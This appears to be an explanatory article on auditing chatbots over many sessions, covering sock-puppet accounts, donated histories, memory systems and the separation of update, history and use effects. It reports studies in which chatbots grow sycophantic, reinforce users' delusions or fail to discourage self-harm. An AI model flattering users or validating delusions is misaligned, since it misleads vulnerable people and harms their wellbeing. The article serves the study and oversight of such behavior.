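# Sock-Puppet Audits and Donated User Data for Tracking Long-Run Chatbot Behavior

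## What changes in a chatbot over many sessions, and who can observe it

Many people use the same chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, for months or years, and its behavior toward them can change over that time. The company may have altered the product, the product may have built up a record of the user, or the user may have started asking for different things. Researchers outside the companies try to measure these changes and establish their causes by running their own accounts, collecting conversation histories that users donate, recording conversations through browser extensions, and asking users what they have noticed.

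Most safety tests examine a single session, which is one uninterrupted period in which a user converses with a chatbot. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), who define the term this way in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that some risks appear only over many sessions. For example, when a user mentions depressive thoughts, they say a trend across conversations gives a fuller picture of the danger than one remark does. They write mainly about changes in users, and note that persuasion spread across sessions is harder to detect than manipulation within one. Gradual changes in the chatbot are also hard to detect, because if its answers become only slightly more flattering each month, no single answer will look odd.

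### What a deployed chatbot consists of

The deployed chatbot, the product people use, is built around a language model, which produces text in response to the text it receives. The provider adds a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation), filters that block or redirect some messages, a memory that carries information between sessions, and an interface with its own menus and defaults. Changing any of these additions can change the chatbot's answers even if the model stays the same.

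According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps use a system prompt at the start of every conversation, and the company revises it periodically. The revisions do not apply to the API, the programming interface through which software queries a model. Most automated tests use the API, so they would miss these changes. In January 2026, according to its *Model release notes*, OpenAI updated the system prompt of one ChatGPT model, GPT-5.2 Instant, to make its default personality more conversational. Nineteen days later, OpenAI updated the model again, in both ChatGPT and the API, to give it a more measured tone. The model's name did not change either time.

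Users also don't all receive the same product on the same day. When OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in May 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers got the enhanced personalization first, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Paying users could also keep the older GPT-5.3 Instant for three months. Two people comparing their experiences that summer might have been using different models, different memory features, or both.

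Social media researchers faced this problem earlier. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, warn against speaking of "the" algorithm of a platform, because many algorithms and an interface work together. In 2016 Facebook added emoji reactions next to its like button, which gave the recommendation software finer data on users' responses. Facebook came to weight the emojis five times as heavily as a like. This small interface change altered what users did, which in turn altered what the system showed them. Critics blamed the weighting for spreading misinformation and violent content, and Facebook eventually reversed it.

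### How memory works across sessions

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) divides a memory system into three parts. An extraction step turns a conversation into short snippets of text. A retrieval step finds snippets from the same user's earlier conversations that are relevant to the new one, and a formatting step inserts them into the model's input. This makes the input longer without changing the model, and the user did not type the added text and may not know about it.

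ChatGPT's memory has gone through three designs, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of the latest one. The "saved memories" of April 2024 were notes that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, usually on a strong cue such as a request to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that compiles memories from many past chats. The 2026 version relies much more on dreaming and also updates memories as time passes, so a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. ChatGPT's stored information about a user can therefore change between sessions.

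Users ask for few of the memories ChatGPT saves. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 saved-memory entries from the ChatGPT records of 80 regular users and found an explicit request behind only 4 percent. They searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed requests phrased differently, but the imbalance is too large for that to explain. About half the entries contained psychological information. One recorded a user's fear of failure in major career decisions, which could make later answers more reassuring.

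The other large products differ in ways that affect measurement. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves individual topics during a chat. Its older design, which a few organizations still use, rewrites a summary every 24 hours. Memory is on by default for individual users, but Claude leaves out subjects such as health and politics unless the user opts in. Subscribers can also have Claude search their old conversations. Gemini's memory was on by default when it reached Britain in April 2026. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* also announced a way to import memories and whole chat histories from competing chatbots, so a day-old Gemini account may hold years of history.

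None of the three products uses all the information it holds in every answer. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for context when it is likely to improve a response, and it can draw on past chats, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. Google's *Personal Intelligence* likewise describes judging, for each prompt, whether past chats or other personal sources would help.

### Drift and its three effects

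Drift is a gradual change in how a deployed chatbot behaves, measured over many sessions. Take a user who discusses her plan to leave her job and open a bakery. In January the chatbot questions many of her ideas, and each month it agrees with her a little more. To put a number on this, researchers can have a judge (a person or a language model that scores conversations for some behavior) count how many of her debatable proposals the chatbot endorses. The score of user *i* at time *t* is then

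*Y = f(V, H, X)*

where *V* is the deployed version that she gets at that time, *H* is the history the system holds on her, and *X* is what she asks. Standing instructions that she wrote herself, such as a request for a warmer tone, fit best under *X*. Since a chatbot can answer the same message differently on two tries, *Y* is best read as an average over repeated answers.

Write 0 for January and 1 for June. Each effect is the change in *Y* when one term moves to its June value and the other two stay where they were:

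- Update effect: *f(V₁, H₀, X₀) − f(V₀, H₀, X₀)*
- History effect: *f(V₀, H₁, X₀) − f(V₀, H₀, X₀)*
- Use effect: *f(V₀, H₀, X₁) − f(V₀, H₀, X₀)*

Some invented figures show how these add up, or fail to.

| Version | History | Questions | Proposals endorsed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | January | January | 40 |
| June | January | January | 46 |
| January | June | January | 50 |
| January | January | June | 43 |
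| June | June | January | 61 |
| June | June | June | 64 |

The update effect is 6 points, the history effect 10 and the use effect 3, for a total of 19, but the observed rise is 24. The remaining 5 points come from version and history acting together. The June version responds more strongly to stored memories, so the same accumulated history adds 15 points under the June version and only 10 under the January one. A study that reports a single history effect therefore has to specify which version it held fixed.

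The use effect is part of the observed change but not part of the drift. If the chatbot would have given the same answers to the same questions in both months, its behavior has not changed, even if the user now gets more agreement. Researchers still have to measure the use effect, or they will mistake it for one of the other effects.

There are real examples of the other two effects. An update effect can be abrupt. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a change to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT conspicuously flattering. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) reports experimental evidence of the history effect in models given two weeks of real interaction context from 38 users. The models tended to be more sycophantic, meaning overly affirmative, when they had this context. The largest increases came with memory profiles of the user, such as 45 percent for Gemini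 2.5 Pro. Because the experiment compared having context with having none, it does not establish that agreement increases month by month. Some models also became more sycophantic with synthetic context that came from no user, which suggests that part of the effect does not depend on what the system has learned about a person.

### Why the effects are entangled

The formula treats *V*, *H* and *X* as if each could move alone. In ordinary use they cannot, because today's answer influences tomorrow's question and both go into the history. If *A* is the chatbot's answer, the next state of the history is

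*H(next) = g(V, H, X, A)*

where *g* stands for the memory system. Suppose an update in March makes the chatbot warmer. The user, encouraged, stops asking whether the bakery is a good idea and starts asking how to find premises. The memory system then records that she has decided to open a bakery, and in April the chatbot answers with that decision as background. By June, the three differences defined above would assign much of the rise to history and use, although without the March update neither would have moved as it did. Withdrawing the update in June would not bring back the January behavior either. The three effects measure what each term does directly, and the full consequences of an update can be larger.

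The provider can also change *g*. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's memory system in June 2026, the same old chats could produce different memories, so *H* changed because *V* had. It seems most sensible to count this as an update effect, since the user's past conversations stayed the same, but a researcher who sees only the altered memories could easily mistake it for a history effect.

Selective retrieval also makes the history effect harder to measure. A probe is a fixed question or scenario that researchers repeat over time or across accounts to compare the answers. If the probe is a factual question about geography, the chatbot may retrieve nothing about the user, and the history effect will appear to be zero. If the probe is about the bakery, the effect could be large. The size of the effect depends on *X*, and a probe has to resemble the conversations in which the chatbot uses the memory.

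### Who can see which term

| | Provider | User | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V*, the version | Knows it for every account | Sees a model name and public announcements | Sees the same, and can test the product from outside |
| *H*, the history | Holds it, except for what it has deleted | Sees a list or summary that may be incomplete | Sees it only if users share it, or on accounts the researcher runs |
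| *X*, the questions | Has them in its logs | Knows them, and why she asked | Sees them only if users share them, or chooses them on accounts the researcher runs |

The provider is the only party with all three, and the only one that could rerun an old version on a current history. Users have only a partial view, even of their own accounts. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory summary as a high-level view that omits some details, and says the sources listed under a personalized answer may not include every factor behind it. Claude's settings list everything in its memory by topic, but Claude can also draw on material outside that list when it searches past chats.

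Users can switch *H* off. Claude allows a chat without memory, ChatGPT has temporary chats with an unpersonalized option, and Gemini has a "Try without personalization" command that regenerates an answer. Asking the same question with and without personalization comes close to changing *H* while holding *V* and *X* fixed, but it compares the current history with no history, rather than with January's.

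*V* is the hardest term for outsiders to observe. Anthropic publishes one version of its core system prompt for current models, which it says it uses in some chats with web search turned off; other chats get a different prompt. The records that users can download help outsiders observe *H* and *X*. Dash and colleagues found messages, times and the name of the model in ChatGPT's records, and Claude's exports include all memory data. But a model name identifies a version only roughly, as the two GPT-5.2 Instant updates show. Testing through the API can't fully replace testing the product, because the two can offer different models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it in the API.

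### Audit designs and the four methods

Researchers faced a similar lack of access with search engines and recommendation systems. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, took their cue from audit studies of discrimination, which US government economists developed in the 1970s. In a typical study of hiring, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under different names and compare the replies. Sandvig and colleagues proposed five designs for online platforms, among them the sock-puppet audit:

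- In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and study it directly.
- In a noninvasive user audit, they ask users about their normal activity on the platform, or ask them to share records of it.
- In a scraping audit, a program sends the platform repeated queries, perhaps through an API, without behaving like a user.
- In a sock-puppet audit, programs impersonate users, usually through false accounts, so that researchers control how the "users" differ.
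- In a crowdsourced or collaborative audit, hired or volunteer humans take the place of those programs.

The Ada Lovelace Institute later listed six methods, counting the API audit separately. Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced design, largely because they expected sock-puppet audits to run into legal trouble. They doubted that code audits would work even with full disclosure, because an algorithm may misbehave only with particular data. The same objection applies to chatbots, because inspecting *V* alone will not reveal what it does with a given *H* and *X*.

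Four methods, adapted from these designs, can follow a chatbot over many sessions.

In a sock-puppet audit of a chatbot, researchers run accounts that each act as a chosen type of user and hold planned conversations with the chatbot. A script or a language model (a user simulator) may write the user's side. The researchers control *X* and build up *H* from nothing, but *V* is whatever the provider serves to those accounts.

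In data donation, users obtain their own records from the provider and give them to researchers. The records contain real questions and can date from long before the study began, but because the conversations have already happened, researchers cannot vary one factor while holding the others constant.

Consenting users can install a browser extension that records their conversations as they happen. The extension misses conversations held before it was installed or on a phone app, but it can capture parts of the interface that a downloaded record may leave out.

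User reports come from surveys, diaries and complaints in which people describe what the chatbot did and how it affected them. These reports can reveal changes that no researcher thought to test for, but they depend on what people notice and remember, and users seldom know which of the three terms has changed.

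## How a sock-puppet audit of a chatbot works

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers control both the questions and the history that each account builds up. They can also accidentally create differences between accounts in many ways, so the details of the set-up matter.

### Personas and accounts

A sock-puppet audit starts with a persona, a written description of the user that an account pretends to be. It can be a paragraph about the woman with the bakery plan or a long list of facts. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of what chatbots store about their users, gave each of two personas about 83 attributes, including age, health and finances. The values were rare but plausible, so if a chatbot later produced one, it had probably come from the account's history rather than general knowledge. A study of drift also needs a persona with a reason to come back every week and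 plans that a chatbot could overpraise.

A persona's writing style can also affect the chatbot's answers. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) found that Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus gave worse answers to prompts in minority dialects of English, and that typos made the problem worse. If two personas differ in both spelling and opinions, researchers can't tell which difference the chatbot responded to.

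The accounts should be as alike as possible, because providers may serve different versions to different customers. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, used the same subscription and settings for all accounts with a given provider. They sent every request from one network and gave each browser session a new profile so that no cookies carried over. A person logged in to each account, and then software took over.

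Some chatbots are hard to audit this way. Jarin and colleagues dropped Grok because its bot detection blocked their software, and Mistral's chatbot because free accounts allowed only about 25 messages a day. They also lost Meta AI and Perplexity, which removed their memory features during the study. A year-long audit would run a greater risk of such changes. Providers' terms of service may also restrict automated use.

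### The product or the API

Testing through the API is much easier, since a program can hold hundreds of conversations without a browser. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports 810 conversations, three for each combination of 30 user profiles and nine models. However, the results describe the models rather than the products that people use, which are built on those models.

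Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues compared the web versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the closest matching API models by sending both identical prompts, seconds apart, with memory off. Across nine benchmarks, the API models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. Some of the largest gaps came from a test of sycophancy based on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The test pairs each post whose writer was in the right with a version rewritten to put the writer in the wrong, and counts a chatbot as sycophantic if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this 28 percentage points more often on the web than through the API, and Gemini 3 Flash, in its fast mode, 19 points more often. GPT-5.3 Instant did it 3 points less often on the web.

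Because the gap differs in size and direction between products, no standard correction can turn an API result into a product result. Adding publicly circulated copies of the providers' system prompts to the API requests reduced the average gap only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Wang and colleagues could match the models only approximately, so part of the gap may come from differences between model versions. In a study of drift, a constant gap would cancel out when researchers compared two months, but the gap changes when a provider revises only the product's system prompt.

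The API's second drawback is that it lacks the products' long-term memory, so researchers have to supply a substitute. *Recalling Too Well* describes placing an invented chat history directly before the test question, or feeding it to one of three commercial memory systems and inserting the snippets that the system returned. The main measure was how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the wrong answer that the history favored. Experiments like this can show that memory makes models more sycophantic, but ChatGPT's own memory system may select different material and have a different effect.

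### Writing the user's side

With a fixed script, every account sends exactly the same messages, but the scripted user can't react to the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot asks where the bakery would be, the next message won't answer the question, and a long conversation soon stops making sense.

A user simulator can answer such questions, but its messages then depend on what the chatbot said. If the July version is warmer than the January one, the simulator may write more confident messages in July, and the chatbot may respond to that confidence with more warmth. The difference between the two months then includes a use effect as well as an update effect. That is acceptable for researchers who want an update's full consequences, but not for those who want only its direct effect.

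A reasonable compromise is to use a simulator for the ordinary sessions, which build up the history, and keep the wording of the probes fixed. Researchers can also run the simulator once and send the saved messages to every account. Neither approach shows whether simulated users resemble real ones.

### Memory, timing and probes

To measure the update effect alone, researchers can turn memory off and start a new chat for every probe. Measuring the history effect requires memory to be on. Jarin and colleagues used three settings: all memory on, past chats deleted but saved memories kept, and everything deleted. The second setting shows what the saved memories do without the old conversations.

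Deleting everything does not reliably reset a used account. Jarin and colleagues waited 48 hours after deletion, then asked about the persona's attributes one by one. In accounts where the persona had never used words such as "remember", ChatGPT still disclosed the stored value in 27 percent of its answers, Copilot in 24 percent and Replika, a companion chatbot, in 13 percent. Claude did so in under 1 percent and Gemini in none, although both disclosed some details in other versions of the test. Researchers who need accounts without a history should therefore open new ones.

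Audits of search engines dealt with a simpler form of memory. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, and got results about the chain's stores in Hawaii. They called this the carry-over effect. Earlier work had found it only when searches were less than 11 minutes apart, so *Investigating Misinformation in Online Marketplaces* (2020), an audit of Amazon, left 20 minutes between searches.

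Waiting longer between sessions will not remove carry-over if a chatbot's memory is designed to keep information from one session to the next. The timing of sessions still matters, because some memory systems work in the background or revise their notes over time. Researchers who compress six months of use into a few days may therefore not be testing the history that a real user would have.

The chatbot may remember the probes, which can affect its later answers. If researchers ask every month whether the bakery loan is wise, the chatbot may save a note that the user worries about the loan, and its answer in June will then reflect the earlier probes. The safest remedy is to run several copies of each account and probe each copy only once, but monthly probes over half a year then require six copies. Some products may offer a temporary chat that reads the memory without adding to it, which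 would let researchers use fewer copies.

Researchers can also test whether the content of the history matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes three conditions for this purpose, in which a model receives no description of the user, the right description, or the description of someone as different as possible. Similarly, researchers could send the bakery probe from an account whose history is about a retired engineer's garden. If the chatbot flatters that account just as much, having any history at all is enough to produce the effect. This is plausible, since Jain and Park saw some models become more sycophantic with context that came from no actual user.

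Finally, judges score the answers. They should not know which account or month an answer came from, and the same judge should score the answers from every month together at the end. If the judge is a language model that its provider updates during the audit, scoring month by month could make the answers appear to drift when only the judge changed. Wang and colleagues saved the complete web page for each answer, which makes it possible to rescore the answers later.

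### Why accounts need twins

Two accounts with the same persona, script and settings will still receive different answers. Hannák and colleagues listed several causes in web search, including A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users, and data centers that hold slightly different copies of the index. Chatbot answers also vary because language models usually generate text with some randomness.

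The standard way to measure this variation is to duplicate accounts. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021), another audit of Amazon, gave each control account a twin that performed the same actions. Any difference between the twins was noise, and a difference between a control account and an account with a different history counted as personalization only if it was larger than that noise. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) applies the same rule to groups, requiring left-leaning and right-leaning accounts to differ from each other more than accounts of the same leaning did.

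Wang and colleagues asked three ChatGPT accounts with the same subscription the same 200 questions about social stereotypes, repeating the set three times. The accounts scored 93.9, 90.7 and 93.8 percent. Three accounts using Claude Haiku ranged from 82.8 to 84.0 percent, and three Gemini accounts were within 0.6 points of one another. The spread among the ChatGPT accounts was not statistically significant, so it may be chance, or OpenAI may have served one account something different. Either way, researchers who tested the second account in January and the third in July could have reported a change of three points when nothing had changed.

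An audit needs to ask the same question from more than one account. Repeating the question on a single account averages out the randomness in the model's text, but if the provider has placed that account in an A/B test, every repeat will contain the same error.

### Separating the update effect from the history effect

Suppose researchers open a set of accounts in January and immediately run a fixed group of probes on them. At the same time, they open a second set with the same persona and hold a weekly session on each of its accounts with memory on. In July they probe the second set and a newly opened third set. The invented figures below give the share of answers that contain flattery.

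| Accounts | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh, opened that month | 20% | 28% |
| In weekly use since January | – | 40% |

Write *V₀* and *V₁* for the January and July versions, ∅ for an empty history, *H₁* for the history that the aged accounts have in July, and *X* for the probes. Then:

- Update effect: *f(V₁, ∅, X) − f(V₀, ∅, X)* = 28 − 20 = 8 points
- History effect: *f(V₁, H₁, X) − f(V₁, ∅, X)* = 40 − 28 = 12 points

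There is no use effect, because the probes stayed the same. This design measures the history effect under the July version, so the history effect includes any combined effect of the new version and the history. The other two effects therefore add up to the full rise of 20 points. Outsiders can't measure the history effect under the January version, because the provider may have withdrawn that version by the time the history exists.

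The main weakness of the design is that the aged accounts built their history under earlier versions of the chatbot. If the provider released a warmer version in March and withdrew it in May, that version would not affect fresh accounts in July, but memories from those weeks could still affect the aged accounts. Some of the 12 points would then be a delayed effect of the March update.

Researchers can roughly estimate the size of this problem by sending the same scripted messages to new accounts in July, so that a similar history forms under the July version. If those accounts receive flattery in 36 percent of answers, 4 of the 12 points come from the way the original history formed, either because of the older versions or because the new accounts went through six months of sessions much faster. Opening a few accounts every month would also show whether flattery increases steadily with the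 length of the history or is high only in accounts that were active in March.

Account age could also affect the results, because a provider may treat new customers differently from old ones. Researchers can test for this by opening accounts in January and leaving them unused until July. If these accounts match the fresh accounts at 28 percent, age alone makes no difference. Each percentage should also come from several accounts. If accounts vary as much as Wang and colleagues' ChatGPT accounts did, comparing single accounts might reveal an update effect of 8 points, but not one of 2.

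### An audit of ChatGPT's web version

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) audited how ChatGPT responds to users who are sliding into delusions or conspiracy theories. They adapted Spiral-Bench, an automated test by their co-author Sam Paech, and held 56 conversations of 20 turns each. They gave each of 14 opening prompts to ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the web version and the API. Five of the openings suggested mania or psychosis, five concerned conspiracies, and four were open-ended. In one opening, the user reports that the elevators keep stopping at the floor they were thinking of.

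Kimi K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, played the user. It was told to act as a trusting "seeker" who could be led into delusional thinking but should not start it. For the web version, research assistants opened new accounts with Plus subscriptions and copied each message across by hand. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every answer for four kinds of good behavior, such as pushing back, and four kinds of bad behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion. They rated each instance from 1 to 3, and one answer could contain several instances. The table gives the average total per turn.

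| | 4o, API | 4o, web | 5, API | 5, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bad behavior | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All good behavior | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Referral to outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

On the web, ChatGPT-5 behaved badly about a third as much as ChatGPT-4o, although it was still more likely to flatter the user than to push back. The difference between the models was larger through the API, where the older one did worse than on the web and the newer one did somewhat better. A researcher who used only the API would have ranked the models correctly but greatly overestimated the improvement.

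The averages also hide changes within conversations. The two web versions referred users to help about equally often overall, but ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's rose until near the end. A single-question probe would miss these changes.

The result most relevant to drift is a change in ChatGPT-5 between August and October 2025. Spiral-Bench had tested the API versions in mid-August, and Kirgis and colleagues tested them again in early October with the same 14 openings. ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behavior as good in August, but clearly more good than bad in October. This comparison relies on GPT-5's grades alone, because the human graders did not score the August conversations. However, ChatGPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, and a change in the simulator or the grader would probably have altered its scores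 too. The API requests carried no memory from earlier sessions, so an update effect is the most likely explanation. OpenAI describes this API model as pointing to whatever version ChatGPT currently uses, so the model can change while its name stays the same.

Tests on two dates can't show whether the change was gradual or sudden. There is also no matching August test of the web version, so it is unclear whether ordinary users saw the same reversal.

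The study was also not designed to measure a history effect. The web conversations took place in temporary chats to keep one from influencing the next, and no simulated user came back for a second session. Kirgis and colleagues could not test memory, though they suspected that it might reinforce delusions. The graders agreed only modestly, with a correlation between the two humans' scores of 0.52 for good and bad behavior overall and 0.21 for sycophancy. The large difference between the two models holds with a different grader, but grades this noisy might not reveal a slow rise in flattery of a few percent a month.

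### Accounts run by language-model agents

Copying messages by hand limits an audit to a few dozen conversations. Language-model agents remove that limit because they can operate a web browser as well as write text. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X for 24 days in November 2024. Each account ran eight sessions a day, each lasting about ten minutes. GPT-4o read every post and used the account's persona to choose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts received more than 200,000 posts.

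The most useful part of the design is the comparison within a persona. Each of the 14 personas had 80 accounts, which all followed identical instructions. Twenty accounts had a profile that matched the persona. In each of the other three groups of 20, the researchers changed the user's age, gender or location, which X could see or infer. If X showed one group different posts, the changed detail was responsible. GPT-4o may imitate an elderly conservative poorly, for example, but it does so equally in all four groups, so a constant bias cancels out.

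Averaged over all personas, the changed details had almost no effect. Within individual personas, 26 of 252 comparisons were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance, and joint tests confirmed that the effects differed between personas. Some personas saw more of a type of content and others saw less, so the effects mostly cancelled out in the average. The same could happen with a chatbot whose memory made it more flattering to anxious users and blunter with confident ones, so an audit of drift needs several personas and should report the results for each one separately.

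Researchers could measure a history effect in this way by giving one persona to 80 chatbot accounts and turning memory on for a random half. The results would probably be noisier than on X, where the agents chose from four actions. On a chatbot, the agents would write whole messages, and small differences in early messages could make the accounts' histories diverge. Morosini and colleagues used only new accounts, which a platform may treat differently from established ones.

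Pairing can help even a small study. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues put nine simulated users through the same kind of 12-turn conversation under three conditions. Intervening at intervals to ground the conversation lowered the chatbot's score for endorsing unsupported beliefs by 0.55 points, on a scale from −1 to 4, compared with no intervention. Each simulated user served as its own comparison, so it did not matter that some were more credulous than others. The result still comes from only nine invented users, single conversations and automated judges.

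### Audits with memory switched on

Very few audits have run accounts on real chatbot products over days or weeks with memory on. The clearest example is *FORGETMENOT*, by Jarin and colleagues, who knew of no earlier study of how commercial chatbots manage their long-term memories. In June and July 2026 they tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They entered each persona's details into its accounts through ordinary-looking conversations, such as requests for help with a task, and then asked the chatbot what information it had about the persona.

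In conversations that never asked the chatbot to remember anything, ChatGPT stored 81 percent of the persona's attributes and Claude stored 31 percent. When the simulated user pasted in texts that happened to contain words like "remember", the share Copilot stored rose from 40 to 65 percent. A script for a drift audit therefore has to specify habits like this, or two accounts with the same persona could end up with very different histories.

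Researchers also can't read an account's full history from its settings page. Asking about attributes one at a time revealed, on average, 21 percentage points more of them than the visible memory did, and Gemini and Copilot displayed none of the stored attributes. Some details emerged only when the researchers requested a task that needed them. Auditors who compare only two accounts' visible memories could therefore wrongly conclude that the accounts' histories match.

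*FORGETMENOT* measured what chatbots store, but did not test whether their answers became more flattering as the history grew. No published audit appears to have tracked flattery, or a similar behavior, for several months on memory-enabled accounts of a major chatbot, and the design with fresh and aged accounts seems to be untried. The time required is probably one reason. Even with only two personas, Jarin and colleagues needed about 400 hours of automated conversation, spread over two months because of usage limits and other constraints.

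## Whether simulated users meet the same chatbot as real users

The results of a sock-puppet audit apply to the public only if the chatbot responds to the researchers' accounts much as it responds to everyone else's. Few studies have checked this by asking a chatbot the same questions through real people's accounts. The most useful is *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025).

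### The same questions from 800 real accounts

Wang, Ho and Koyejo recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. The participants pasted 13 prompts into their own chatbots, starting a new chat each time, and copied the answers into a survey. Nine prompts asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies the user might like. Two were multiple-choice questions on medicine, and two asked whether an action was ethically acceptable.

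The researchers also sent the prompts through the API to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no information about a user. They then created three kinds of simulated user by adding text before the question:

- Random history: a past conversation picked at random from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.
- Relevant history: a WildChat conversation close in meaning to the question.
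- Written profile: a short persona, such as a mayor who wants better public health services, plus five personal statements, such as having eight grandchildren.

When asked for companies, the API recommended Tesla in 93 percent of answers and Patagonia in 91 percent, compared with 35 and 37 percent in real accounts. Real accounts produced more varied answers than the API on all nine recommendation questions. Simulated users with random or relevant histories got less varied answers than real users, while those with written profiles tended to get more varied answers than real users. Answers from real accounts also varied on questions with a correct answer. On one medical question, they included all four options, some of which the API never chose.

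Wang, Ho and Koyejo also asked 514 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as ten simulated users with random histories and ten with profiles. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower for every simulated user than in any run without an added history or profile. The comparison used only the API, so differences between the API and the product can't explain the lower scores. However, the added text described strangers and was irrelevant to most of the questions, so the result shows that extra text changes a model's answers, but not that the model adapts to a person.

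### What the gap contains

It is tempting to attribute the whole fall from 93 to 35 percent to personalization. But the real accounts differed from the API requests in having a history and also in running on the web product. With ∅ for an empty history, the measured gap *f(web, H, X) − f(API, ∅, X)* is the sum of two parts:

- Product gap: *f(web, ∅, X) − f(API, ∅, X)*
- History effect: *f(web, H, X) − f(web, ∅, X)*

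The study did not measure *f(web, ∅, X)*, the web chatbot's answers with memory off, so it can't separate the effect of memory from the difference between the web product and the API. Wang, Baumann and colleagues later found that web and API answers differed even with memory off, so the product probably has some effect. Participants could have supplied this measurement by asking each question again with memory off.

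Some details of the procedure also make the history effect hard to judge. The researchers told ChatGPT users to check that memory was on and invited them to fill in custom instructions, which probably made their accounts more personalized than usual. But these users did not need to have had an account beforehand, so others may have had no history. Half of the 1,606 people who started the survey dropped out, some because they did not want to create or log in to a chatbot account. When the researchers inspected 32 usable links to participants' chats, they found earlier messages in four, although participants were supposed to start a new chat.

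*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence that a real history matters. The researchers sent models parts of real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions or other psychological harm while using chatbots. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 percent of cases, and in 41.1 percent when 350 more of the preceding messages were included. All the tests used the API, so differences between the API and the chatbot product can't explain the increase. But the additional messages came from the same conversation, and a product's memory would pass on only selected parts of earlier conversations.

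### Why equal variety is not enough

Wang, Ho and Koyejo consider written profiles promising because they produce at least as much variety as real accounts, provided that researchers can also match the distribution of answers. That condition matters, because variety alone reveals little about whether a simulation is accurate. One of the study's measures was entropy,

*E = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ*

where *pₖ* is the share of recommendations that went to company *k*. The formula ignores which company is which. If real users mostly got outdoor brands and simulated users got banks in the same proportions, the entropy would be identical.

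Even if simulated and real users were recommended the same companies equally often, a simulated user might not get the same answer as a similar real person. Suppose half the real users are drivers, who get Tesla, and half are hikers, who get Patagonia. The totals would be the same if half the simulated users were drivers who got Patagonia and half were hikers who got Tesla. The study could not check for this because its simulated users were not modeled on its participants. The researchers also drew the two parts of each profile at random, so a serving mayor could be retired. Such odd combinations may explain some of the extra variety.

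Checking individual matches would require simulated users based on real people, for example on their donated conversations. A study of drift would also have to show that the chatbot's answers to simulated and real users change in the same way over time. The 2025 study compared the two groups only once, using models and memory systems that the providers have since replaced.

### How simulated users write

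The simulated users in that study all asked fixed questions. When a language model writes the user's messages, they can also be unrealistic. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) had simulators attempt the tasks from 1,000 real chatbot conversations. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people and 31 simulators to play customers of the same AI customer-service agent in 165 tasks, such as changing a flight. The word counts below come from the first study and the other figures from the second.

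| | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Words written per conversation | 150 | 309 to 2,102 for models prompted with a persona; 90 for a model trained on real users' messages |
| Messages that were short | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that were polite | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |

Simulated users also gave more praise and revealed more about themselves than real customers did. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulated user would supply the full name, email address, order number and date all at once. Real customers were more likely to complain that a fee was ridiculous.

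These habits could bias an audit of flattery in either direction. A simulated user that reveals more than a real one gives the chatbot more to store in memory, which could exaggerate the history effect. But if the simulated user rarely objects, the audit won't show whether the chatbot gives in when a user pushes back.

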